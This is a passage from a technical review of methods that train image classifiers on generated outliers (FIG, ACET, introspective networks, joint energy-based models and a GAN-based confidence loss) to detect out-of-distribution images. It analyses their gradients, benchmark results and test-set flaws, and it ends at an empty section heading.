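The update treats the outliers as fixed images, even though changing the classifier's weights also changes the generator. The next round compensates by drawing new samples. Zhao and colleagues continue until the sampler finds hardly any images to which the classifier assigns high confidence, but they give no numerical threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on generated images fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, the value for ten equally likely classes, while confidence on the training images stayed high. The loss therefore has its immediate intended effect, but these results don't show whether it also lowers confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things.

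### Two ways to penalise confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues penalise the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, while FIG penalises low entropy. Both favour equal class probabilities, but they differ in how hard they push a confident prediction. With $p_k=q_\theta(k\mid x')$ and $K$ classes, the derivatives with respect to the logit of class $k$ are

$$\frac{\partial(-H)}{\partial f_k}=p_k\,(\log p_k+H)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial f_k}=p_k-\frac{1}{K}.$$

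For the earlier image with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the derivatives of the entropy penalty are 0.20 for cat, −0.13 for dog and −0.07 for truck. The penalty therefore pushes the cat logit down a third as hard as the uniform target does. The table shows the derivative for the top logit as the prediction becomes more confident.

| Logits | Confidence | Entropy penalty | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
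| (1, 0.5, 0) | 50.6% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 93.6% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| (8, 2, 0) | 99.7% | 0.017 | 0.66 |
| (16, 4, 0) | 99.9994% | 0.00008 | 0.67 |

When confidence is low, the uniform target and the entropy penalty push almost equally hard. As confidence approaches 100%, the push from the uniform target levels off at $1-1/K$, while the push from the entropy penalty falls nearly to zero. In the last row, the entropy penalty's push is almost 9,000 times weaker than the uniform target's.

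This is a problem for FIG, whose sampler seeks out images with confidence close to 100%. The confidence curve shows that fine-tuning overcomes it. A prediction at 99.7% still produces a usable gradient, which grows as the confidence starts to fall. But fine-tuning may start slowly, and it corrects the most extreme mistakes the least.

The weak gradient does help when the generator happens to produce a recognisable dog and the classifier labels it as one with near certainty. The entropy penalty barely disturbs that prediction, while the uniform target would push against it at almost full strength. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two penalties within FIG, so it is unclear which effect matters more.

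*Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), a later paper from the same group, combines them. Its training maximises the usual log-probability of the correct label plus a multiple of

$$R(x)=\sum_k\big(P(k)-p_k\big)\log p_k,$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of training images in class $k$. If the classes are equally common, $P(k)=1/K$ and $R=H-L_{\text{out}}$. Maximising it raises the entropy and lowers the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution together, so the second part keeps pushing after the first has faded.

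### Gains over the original classifier and over noise

Zhao and colleagues trained four standard image networks as classifiers on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned each classifier with FIG. They tested the classifiers on images from LSUN, which shows scenes, and from TinyImageNet, Caltech256 and COCO, which show mostly objects. Each collection supplied two test sets, one of whole photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels and one of random patches cropped to that size. This shrinking and cropping procedure comes from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector.

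In their noise control, the training loop stays the same and Gaussian noise replaces the sampler's images. They also compared FIG with four other methods:

- mixup, which trains on blends of two training images;
- training on adversarial examples;
- the joint confidence loss, which trains a GAN alongside the classifier;
- DeConf-C*, which changes how the classifier computes its confidence and uses no outliers.

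The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the eight test sets, with the best of these four in the fifth column.

| Training data | Network | Before | Noise | Best other | FIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 92.1 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | VGG19 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| SVHN | ShuffleNetV2 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| SVHN | DenseNet100 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
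| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNetV2 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet100 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet100 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 91.6 | 93.1 |

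FIG improved on the original classifier in all twelve cases. For ResNet18, noise alone produced 5.9 of the 6.4 points gained on SVHN and 0.5 of the 3.8 gained on CIFAR-10, but it made detection slightly worse on CIFAR-100. The other networks followed this pattern less consistently. On SVHN, noise accounted for most of VGG19's gain, about half of DenseNet100's and very little of ShuffleNetV2's. On CIFAR-100, it accounted for 2.8 of the 6.6 points VGG19 gained.

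This is good evidence that the generated images do more than random noise, but the control does not isolate the reason. Unlike Gaussian noise, FIG's outliers are images that the classifier gets wrong, and they change as it learns. The experiments do not include the adversarial noise of Hein and colleagues, which would have been a closer comparison because it also targets the classifier's current mistakes.

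FIG's lead over the best alternative is usually small. Mixup beats FIG on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, DeConf-C* ties with it on SVHN with DenseNet100, and in five other cases FIG leads by less than one point. Zhao and colleagues report average improvements of 3.29%, 5.34% and 9.01% on the three datasets, but these are averages over all the competing methods, including the weak ones. They give no error bars. *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet18 over five trials and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.7 points, depending on the test set. Averaging over eight test sets would reduce that variation, but a lead of 0.2 points would still be weak evidence that FIG is better.

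FIG also scores lower than other methods on some individual test sets. With ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, the joint confidence loss scored 92.9% on resized Caltech256 images and FIG scored 88.0%. Zhao and colleagues accept such results in exchange for a better average.

Fine-tuning also helps detectors that don't use confidence. Zhao and colleagues also tried ODIN and three detectors that use the network's internal features. Fine-tuning helped in all 60 combinations of dataset, network and detector. The largest gain was from 77.9% to 96.2%, for DenseNet100 on SVHN with a detector based on correlations between features.

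### Accuracy and larger images

Any of these methods could make a classifier worse at its original task. Zhao and colleagues check for this with the harmonic mean of AUROC and accuracy. The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which always lies between the two numbers, but the printed values for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are near 47 although the AUROC figures are above 90. They evidently left out the factor of 2. This does not affect the ranking, and doubling the CIFAR-10 values gives 93.2 before fine-tuning and 95.0 after.

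The accuracies can be calculated from these values and the known AUROC figures. If the printed values are for ResNet18, accuracy went from about 96.4% to 96.3% on SVHN, from 95.3% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100. Rounding makes each figure uncertain by a few tenths of a point. FIG therefore seems to lower accuracy by less than one point. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 73% on CIFAR-100 for the joint confidence loss.

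For larger images, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on MiniImageNet and tested it on photographs of flowers, Caltech256 objects and textures, again in resized and cropped versions. FIG had the best AUROC on all six test sets, averaging 84.4%, compared with 81.4% for DeConf-C* and 78.9% for noise. The paper does not list the AUROC before fine-tuning, but the harmonic means imply about 79%. Fine-tuning on noise apparently had no effect here, and FIG added around five points.

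### How many outliers to generate

The main setting in FIG's loss is the number of outliers per training image. Zhao and colleagues call it $K$, but this report calls it $r$ because $K$ already stands for the number of classes. They tried values of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. At $r=0$ the classifier just trains for longer on its usual images. Detection improved as $r$ rose to 0.1 and declined beyond that, so they recommend values between 0.01 and 0.1. They measured this on the same eight test sets as the main results, so those results may slightly overstate how well the default of 0.1 works.

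Their explanation for the decline is that some generated images are ID. A larger set of outliers contains more of these, and the penalty then lowers the classifier's confidence on images it should recognise. (ATOL, a later method, tries to make such mistaken outliers harmless.)

The explanation does not fit the loss as printed. Each term is an average, so generating ten times as many images makes the average less noisy but does not change the weight of the penalty or the expected proportion of ID images. The decline may instead come from something like batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. If the training images and the outliers pass through the network together, a large share of static would distort the statistics for the training images.

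The evidence that some samples are ID is also weak. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 images from the generator before fine-tuning and 1,000 after, kept those with a confidence above 90%, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a plane. The earlier images lay apart from the known classes, and the later ones lay among them. But if the plot uses the classifier's features, an image that the classifier confidently mislabels as a dog could also appear among the real dogs.

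They argue elsewhere that ID samples do little harm. If every generated image were ID, the loss would reduce to an established penalty on overconfidence, which can improve a classifier's accuracy on new images. This argument is hard to reconcile with blaming ID samples for the decline.

### Whether the outliers must come from the same classifier

Zhao and colleagues suspected that each classifier has its own blind spots. To test this on CIFAR-10, they separated the network that the sampler uses to make outliers (the "teacher") from the classifier that trains on them (the "student"). In ordinary FIG, the teacher and student are the same network.

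Detection was worse than with ordinary FIG when the teacher had the student's architecture but frozen weights. This makes sense because the penalty's gradient vanishes once the student's predictions are uncertain on everything a frozen teacher produces, even if the student is still confidently wrong on other inputs. A teacher that changes with the student keeps producing samples on which the student is confidently wrong.

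Frozen teachers with a different architecture generally did worse still. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the outliers are specific to one model and do not transfer well. However, it is unclear whether the frozen teachers were trained. The paper's text describes them as standard classifiers, meaning trained ones, but the figure caption calls them "randomly initialized". If the caption is right, the experiment mainly shows that an untrained network makes a poor teacher.

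They also trained a classifier from scratch for 200 passes, updating the generator before each one, but this did worse than fine-tuning. Early in training, the network's confident predictions are nearly arbitrary, so its outliers carry little information about the finished classifier's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training from scratch did better than fine-tuning with real outliers, which are equally informative at every stage.

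### What the test sets measure

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, half of FIG's average lead over noise comes from two of the eight test sets, resized LSUN and resized TinyImageNet. The standard versions of both have a known defect. FIG beat noise by 6.2 points on resized LSUN and 7.1 on resized TinyImageNet, and by 1.1 to 3.9 points on the other six.

Shrinking a photograph properly involves averaging neighbouring pixels. A crude method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, which turns fine texture into jagged speckle, known as aliasing. *CSI* (2020) found this noise in the widely used resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet. To show how much it matters, the paper introduces a detector with no neural network, which sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the CIFAR-10 average. The detector reached an AUROC of 95.7% on LSUN and 90.5% on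 ImageNet. On versions with better resizing, it scored 44.1% and 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Other work supports this. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized LSUN in several ways and found that leading detectors' results varied widely with the method. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the crude method just described, gave unusually low false-positive rates. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that linear interpolation also leaves severe aliasing, so it uses a more sophisticated method.

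According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), every cropped LSUN and TinyImageNet image in the files distributed with ODIN has a different flaw, a black frame two pixels wide, apparently added by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues say they follow ODIN's procedure, but they don't say which resizing method they used or whether they used ODIN's files. If their images do contain speckle, FIG could benefit more than most methods, because its static-filled outliers may train the classifier to treat fine-grained noise as a sign of an outlier. Consistent with this suspicion, FIG scored 99.0% on both resized LSUN and resized TinyImageNet, although TinyImageNet should be harder than LSUN's scenes because it is near OOD for CIFAR-10.

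Shrinking artefacts are unlikely to explain everything, because FIG also beat noise by 10.2 points for the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 on COCO images that were cropped rather than shrunk. But a 32×32-pixel patch of a large photograph often shows only a bit of wall or sky, so this doesn't test near-OOD detection either.

The usual near-OOD test for a CIFAR-10 classifier is CIFAR-100, whose images need no resizing. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test, but a 2022 follow-up from the same group, *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, ran it on eight methods that train on outliers or altered images. The methods scored between 82.9% and 89.8%. An ordinary classifier scored 87.0% in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so the best of the eight gained less than three points, and some may have made near-OOD detection worse.

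The follow-up papers also show how much an average depends on the choice of test sets. On their eight collections, the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet18 averages 78.7%, compared with 91.2% in the FIG experiments. Much of the difference comes from collections of birds, dogs and pets, on which it scores between 61.5% and 68.0%. CIFAR-10 has classes for birds, dogs and cats, so the test penalizes a classifier for confidently and correctly calling a sparrow a bird. COCO, which the FIG experiments use, also contains cats, dogs and trucks. *CSI* removed classes such as "airliner" and "ambulance" from its corrected ImageNet set to avoid this kind of overlap.

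### Later comparisons

The FIG experiments don't include a classifier trained on real outliers. *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection* compares FIG with outlier exposure on real images, using four networks, eleven test sets and five trials for each result. All the OOD detection methods, including FIG, clearly beat the ordinary classifier, and the paper's own method performed best. The real outliers came from TinyImageNet, which is also one of the test collections, so the methods trained on it have an advantage over FIG.

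The cross-class vicinity paper cites FIG but doesn't compare against it. It uses much simpler outliers, each the average of ten random training images. These raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 78.7% to 82.4%, and the program made about 71,000 of them a second, compared with 556 for FIG's sampler. Gaussian noise did worse than the averaged images in the same setup. This agrees with FIG's noise control that outliers should depend on something more specific than noise, but the averaged images needed only the training data, without any search through the classifier.

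Both of these papers share FIG's first author, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that complex detectors whose settings are tuned on Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations may overfit to them and fail on real test data. That paper did not study classifier training, but FIG might have a similar problem because its outliers combine heavy noise with an adversarial search. A test on CIFAR-100 or on properly resized photographs would therefore be the most useful addition to the evidence.

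## Other classifiers that generate their own training samples

Several methods older than FIG also train a classifier on inputs found by searching through the classifier itself. The closest to FIG is Hein and colleagues' training on adversarial noise. Their method did not help on the CIFAR-100 test, which is missing from the FIG experiments. Introspective networks and the joint energy-based model are instead designed to generate samples that resemble the training data, and they train the classifier to tell those samples from real ones.

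### Searching for confident noise

The method of Hein and colleagues, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), starts from one of their blurred noise images, $z$. It searches nearby for the image $u$ on which the classifier is most confident, and the loss penalises that confidence:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log q_\theta(k\mid u)\Big].$$

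The condition under the first maximum limits each pixel's change to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes 40 gradient steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a pixel to that limit. Half of every batch is noise, so the search adds about 40 forward and backward passes for each training image. FIG adds between 1 and 10, and only during fine-tuning, whereas ACET trains from scratch.

The search does fix a problem that training on plain noise does not. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on plain noise had an average confidence of only 10% on fresh noise, but 98.5% after a 200-step search near each noise image. Training on searched noise reduced the 98.5% to 11.2%. A classifier can evidently make confident mistakes very close to inputs it handles correctly, which supports FIG's premise that random outliers are not enough.

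The benefit for real photographs is much less even. The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the test sets.

| Training data | OOD test images | Ordinary | Plain noise | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
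| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, both kinds of noise greatly improved the detection of house numbers but did not improve the detection of CIFAR-100 or classrooms. Searching added only 0.3 points on house numbers. It added more for the SVHN classifier. This is roughly the reverse of FIG's results for ResNet18, where the search mattered on CIFAR-10 but barely did on SVHN. The controls may partly explain the difference, since Hein and colleagues' blurred noise is probably a stronger baseline than Gaussian noise. The test sets also differ, and FIG's may contain speckle from resizing.

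The CIFAR-100 result is the most informative for FIG. Neither FIG's outliers nor ACET's look like objects, and both methods make the classifier unsure about the outliers they generate, so it would be a little surprising if FIG did much better than ACET on CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

### Confidence far from the data

ACET cannot remove the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Stated formally, for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a factor $\alpha>0$ and a class $k$ for which $q(k\mid\alpha x)\ge 1-\epsilon$. Once $\alpha x$ has entered its final linear region, the logit of class $l$ is $\alpha\,v_l\cdot x+a_l$, where the vector $v_l$ and the number $a_l$ are fixed. The softmax formula then gives

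$$q(k\mid\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k}e^{\alpha(v_l-v_k)\cdot x+a_l-a_k}}.$$

If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$, every exponent goes to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence goes to 1. With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a logit gap of 6.9. If the constants are equal and the gap widens by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, $\alpha = 14$ is enough. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 raises the $\alpha$ needed, but the confidence still goes to 1.

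Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale up random noise before the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both.

Images scaled up this far fall outside the allowed pixel range, but clipping them back to it does not solve the problem. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier still gave 99.9% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%. With ACET, the share was 3.4% on CIFAR-10 but still 50.2% on SVHN. The theorem also applies to a ReLU network after FIG, whose sampler only generates images within the pixel range.

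### Introspective networks

*Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets* (Jin, Lazarow and Tu, 2017) presents a method for reducing ordinary classification errors. A dog detector, for example, learns from photographs of dogs and of other things, but not from the strange images that it would wrongly accept as dogs. The method generates such images, called pseudo-negatives, and adds them to the training set labeled "not a dog".

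The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If positive and negative examples are equally common,

$$p(x\mid +)=\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)}\,p(x\mid -).$$

An accurate classifier and a distribution of negatives are thus enough to define a distribution of positives. Jin and colleagues take Gaussian noise as the starting distribution and reweight it by the classifier's odds. An image that the classifier considers 90% likely to be positive gets a weight of 9, and one at 99% gets a weight of 99. The logarithm of the odds is the logit of a two-class network, so a program can look for heavily weighted images by following the logit's gradient. The full procedure is:

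1. Train the classifier on the labelled data.
2. Start from Gaussian noise and change the pixels by gradient steps that raise the logit, for example until the classifier accepts the image as positive.
3. Add the new images to the training set as negatives, and keep those from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Return to the second step, and stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

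On handwritten digits, they added 200 pseudo-negatives per round. Adding Langevin noise to the steps or running the search for longer made little difference.

If each new classifier improves on the last, the pseudo-negatives come to follow the same distribution as the real positives. This is good for generating images, but the classifier would then be learning to reject images that look like real positives, such as dogs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that late pseudo-negatives could hurt classification, and they use held-out data to decide when to stop.

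With more than two classes, the method generates pseudo-negatives for each class $k$ and penalises them by $\log(1+e^{f_k})$. This lowers the logit of that class and leaves the others unchanged, so the classifier can still be confident. For example, if training lowered the earlier image's cat logit from 4 to −4 and left its dog and truck logits at 1 and 0, the classifier would label the image a dog with 73% confidence.

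On CIFAR-10, the method cut the error of a ResNet-32 from 12.38% to 11.46%. Using noise instead of the pseudo-negatives cut it to 11.94%, nearly half of the improvement. When the training data included the usual shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the method cut the error from 7.06% to 6.70%. Training took about twice as long. Of the 5,111 altered digits that fooled the ordinary digit classifier, only 3,134 also fooled the one trained with the method. Jin and colleagues did not test OOD detection.

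A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Introspective Generative Modeling* (Lazarow, Jin and Tu, 2017), focuses on the generator rather than the classifier. Its method requires a chain of 60 to 200 networks and takes a second or two to generate one 64×64 image. *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2017) generates good images with a single network by using a loss from GAN training. On digits, its version of a ResNet-32 misclassified 2.1% of adversarial examples, compared with 11.3% for the ordinary network, but its error on normal digits was slightly higher (0.48% against 0.45%).

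In a side experiment directly relevant to FIG, Lee and colleagues searched through the discriminator of a GAN trained on faces for images that it would accept as real. They found images that looked nothing like faces. When they searched a network with the same architecture that had been trained on the results of its own searches, they found recognisable faces. The discriminator was also trained on many fake images, but a different network had generated them. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with frozen teachers also suggest that a network's blind spots persist unless it is trained on inputs found by searching that same network.

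### The joint energy-based model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, turned the whole classifier into a model of its training data. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) keeps the softmax probabilities and uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, to define a density over images:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)},\qquad p(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}.$$

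Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give −14.07, so an image with those logits has the same class probabilities but $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the density. Ordinary training puts no direct constraint on this level. JEM therefore adds two terms to the usual loss, one for a real image $x$ and one for a sample $\hat{x}$ from the model:

$$-\log q(y\mid x)+E(x)-E(\hat{x}).$$

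Training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of samples. (The paper's printed algorithm reverses the signs of the two energy terms.) If the samples come to be distributed like the data, the effects of the two terms cancel and the density stops changing, whereas FIG's training has no such equilibrium.

The two samplers behave similarly on an ordinary classifier, so JEM's ID-like samples are due more to its training than to its energy formula. Grathwohl and colleagues showed this by starting from noise and searching for images that a classifier would classify as "car" with over 90% confidence. The search produced unstructured noise with an ordinary classifier, but parts of cars were visible with JEM. FIG's search would therefore be a poor source of outliers for a network trained like JEM.

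JEM also does not train the classifier to give uncertain predictions. For a sample with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the derivatives of the penalty with respect to the logits are the class probabilities, 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so a training step lowers all three logits. When the probabilities are equal, the step still lowers every logit, by the same amount, which changes the density but not the prediction.

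Grathwohl and colleagues tried confidence, density, and the size of the gradient of the log-density as OOD scores on CIFAR-10 models. They included the gradient because an image can sit on a narrow peak of high density that holds almost no total probability, and the density changes quickly on such a peak. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| OOD test images | Ordinary, confidence | JEM, confidence | JEM, density | JEM, gradient |
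|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93 | 89 | 67 | 83 |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 | 77 | 75 | 65 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 87 | 67 | 82 |
| CelebA (faces) | 62 | 79 | 75 | 79 |
| Uniform noise | 97 | 41 | 100 | 100 |

JEM's density results were encouraging in 2019, because Glow, a well-known generative model, scored 5% on SVHN, nearly always rating house numbers as more probable than the photographs it was trained on. JEM looks less impressive next to an ordinary classifier's confidence, which it beat by 17 points on faces and 2 on CIFAR-100 but did worse than elsewhere. On uniform noise, JEM's density was a perfect detector while its confidence did worse than chance, as one might expect from a loss that controls the level of the logits and not their spread.

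Sampling takes most of the computation, because each update needs 20 Langevin steps and each step is about as much work as an ordinary training iteration. Twenty steps are enough only because most samples continue from a buffer of 10,000 earlier ones. Starting every sample from fresh noise, as FIG does, required at least 80 steps, and those runs still failed late in training. The models took about 36 hours to train on one GPU and regularly diverged, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with different settings. FIG avoids most of these problems because it needs outliers, which are easier to generate than realistic samples.

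Later researchers tried to reduce the instability. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the objective and changes the training procedure for speed and stability. In *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, Sustek (2023) argues that poor samples unbalance the two energy terms, and corrects the balance. Sustek also adds a term that encourages more certain predictions, which is nearly the opposite of what outlier training does.

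### Energy models in 2025 and 2026

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines JEM with adversarial training. Its method, EB-JDAT, searches for the highest-energy version of a training photograph within a tiny distance of the original, at first 8 brightness levels out of 255. Training then closes the energy gap between the two. A JEM sampler runs alongside. The search raises energy, whereas FIG's lowers it, because EB-JDAT looks for versions of familiar images to which the model wrongly assigns low probability.

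On CIFAR-10, their best version classified 90.4% of normal images correctly and 66.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks. The original JEM scored 92.9% and 4.3%. The adversarial search takes only five steps, partly because longer searches risk a collapse in training. Training took 67 hours on one GPU, and Jiang and colleagues estimate about 1,438 hours for a competing method that trains on a million images from a diffusion model. They did not measure OOD detection, and accuracy on slightly altered images of the training classes is little evidence of how well the classifier detects images of anything else.

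The most recent OOD figures come from *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026), whose model is not a classifier. Zemouri jointly trained an energy function and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) on handwritten digits. Each sample goes through ten Langevin steps, then the autoencoder, then ten more Langevin steps. The energy separated digits from OOD images with an AUROC between 96.8% and 98.35%. These are the best scores reached during training, and Zemouri does not name the OOD images, so the scores are hard to compare with other results.

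The best detector was often not the best generator. When the training checkpoint was chosen for the widest energy gap between real digits and samples, the model generated some of the worst images, and in several cases it seemed to produce only a few kinds of digit. OOD detection may not need the realistic samples that JEM training takes so much effort to produce.

Another line of work removes the sampler. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, compared models that both classify and generate table rows, on 29 datasets. They note that the sampling loop dominates the cost of training an energy model. One of their JEM variants avoids it by adding noise to a real row $x$, then adding noise again to get $M$ altered rows $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_M$, and minimising the average over the data of

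$$\log\Big[w+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{E(x)-E(\tilde{x}_j)}\Big],$$

where $w$ is a small constant for stability. The loss falls as the real row's energy drops below that of its altered copies. It takes $M+1$ energy evaluations, which can run in parallel, and one backward pass.

The energy models classified competitively but generated less realistic rows than the other kinds of model, and a separate classifier and generator were usually at least as good as any joint model. The saving also has a drawback for outlier training: the altered rows are made by applying random noise to real ones, without searching for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so confident mistakes far from the data could easily remain.

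## Training a separate generator against the classifier

FIG searches for every outlier from scratch, whereas a trained generator network can turn random noise into an outlier in a single forward pass. The classifier can influence what the generator learns to produce. The best-known method trains the generator to produce boundary samples, which are images at the low-density edge of the training distribution. It greatly improved detection in its original experiments, but later results were more mixed, and even on two-dimensional data its generator left parts of the boundary empty. Training the generator to produce outliers that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class is closer to FIG and seems better, though there is little evidence for this.

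### A GAN that aims for the edge of the data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. Both train on the same objective, with opposite aims:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

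The discriminator raises this value by assigning real images probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0. A generated image assigned a probability of 0.1 contributes $\log 0.9$, or −0.11. If the generator improves until the discriminator assigns the image 0.6, the contribution falls to −0.92. In theory, training reaches equilibrium when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator assigns 0.5 to every image.

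A generator that good would be useless for outlier training, since all its images would be ID. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, therefore brought the classifier into the objective. (They are a different group from the developers of the Wasserstein introspective networks.) Their joint confidence loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\;&\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid G(z))\big)\big]\\&+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].\end{aligned}$$

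The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, with weight $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $U$ and the classifier's prediction for a generated image. It is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. It equals the outlier exposure penalty minus the constant $\log K$, so it has the same gradient with respect to the logits. It is 1.30 for the earlier image with logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 0.08 for the one with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0. The second line is the GAN objective, which doesn't involve the classifier.

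The classifier and the generator are both trained to reduce the divergence. The generator does so by producing images that the classifier labels with low confidence, while the GAN objective keeps those images close to real ones. For example, a blurry cross between a cat and a dog would meet both conditions.

Lee and colleagues justify this by treating $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ as a rough proxy for the density of the training data, so that images with a low divergence count as low-density. By that measure, the confident image above has 3.4 times the density of the hesitant one. The proxy works only if the classifier is already unsure outside the training distribution, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. The generator also moves towards images on which the classifier is already unsure, even though the classifier has least to learn from them.

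Training alternates between the networks:

1. Draw some noise vectors and training images, and update the discriminator to tell generated images from real ones.
2. Draw new noise, and update the generator to fool the discriminator and reduce the divergence.
3. Draw new noise and labelled training images, and update the classifier on the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the divergence.
4. Repeat until training settles.

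The trained classifier works without the other two networks, so detection requires no extra computation. The discriminator's update raises the objective, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to say that the procedure is guaranteed to converge because every update lowers it.

### A hundred outliers near the data

Lee and colleagues based their case for boundary samples on a two-dimensional example. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions inside a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis. A small network trained with 100 outliers scattered across the whole square remained overconfident around the two classes. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the classes and unsure everywhere else, even in the outer area, which contained no training outliers.

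The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the same number of points is 6.25 times as dense. If evenly spaced, the points would be 4 units apart instead of 10. The wider gaps in the larger square let the network extend its confident regions well beyond the data. Lee and colleagues expect that enough outliers from the large square would work just as well, but images have far too many dimensions for that. With 3,072 pixel values, making a cube's sides 2.5 times as long multiplies its volume by about $10^{1222}$. But the edge of the data is also enormous in that many dimensions, and a generator has to cover it.

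Training on outliers that lie on only one side of the data can make a classifier worse at detecting other outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with real photographs of house numbers as outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it detected 99.8% of the house numbers in the test set, but its detection rate on LSUN's scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

### Detection rates on photographs

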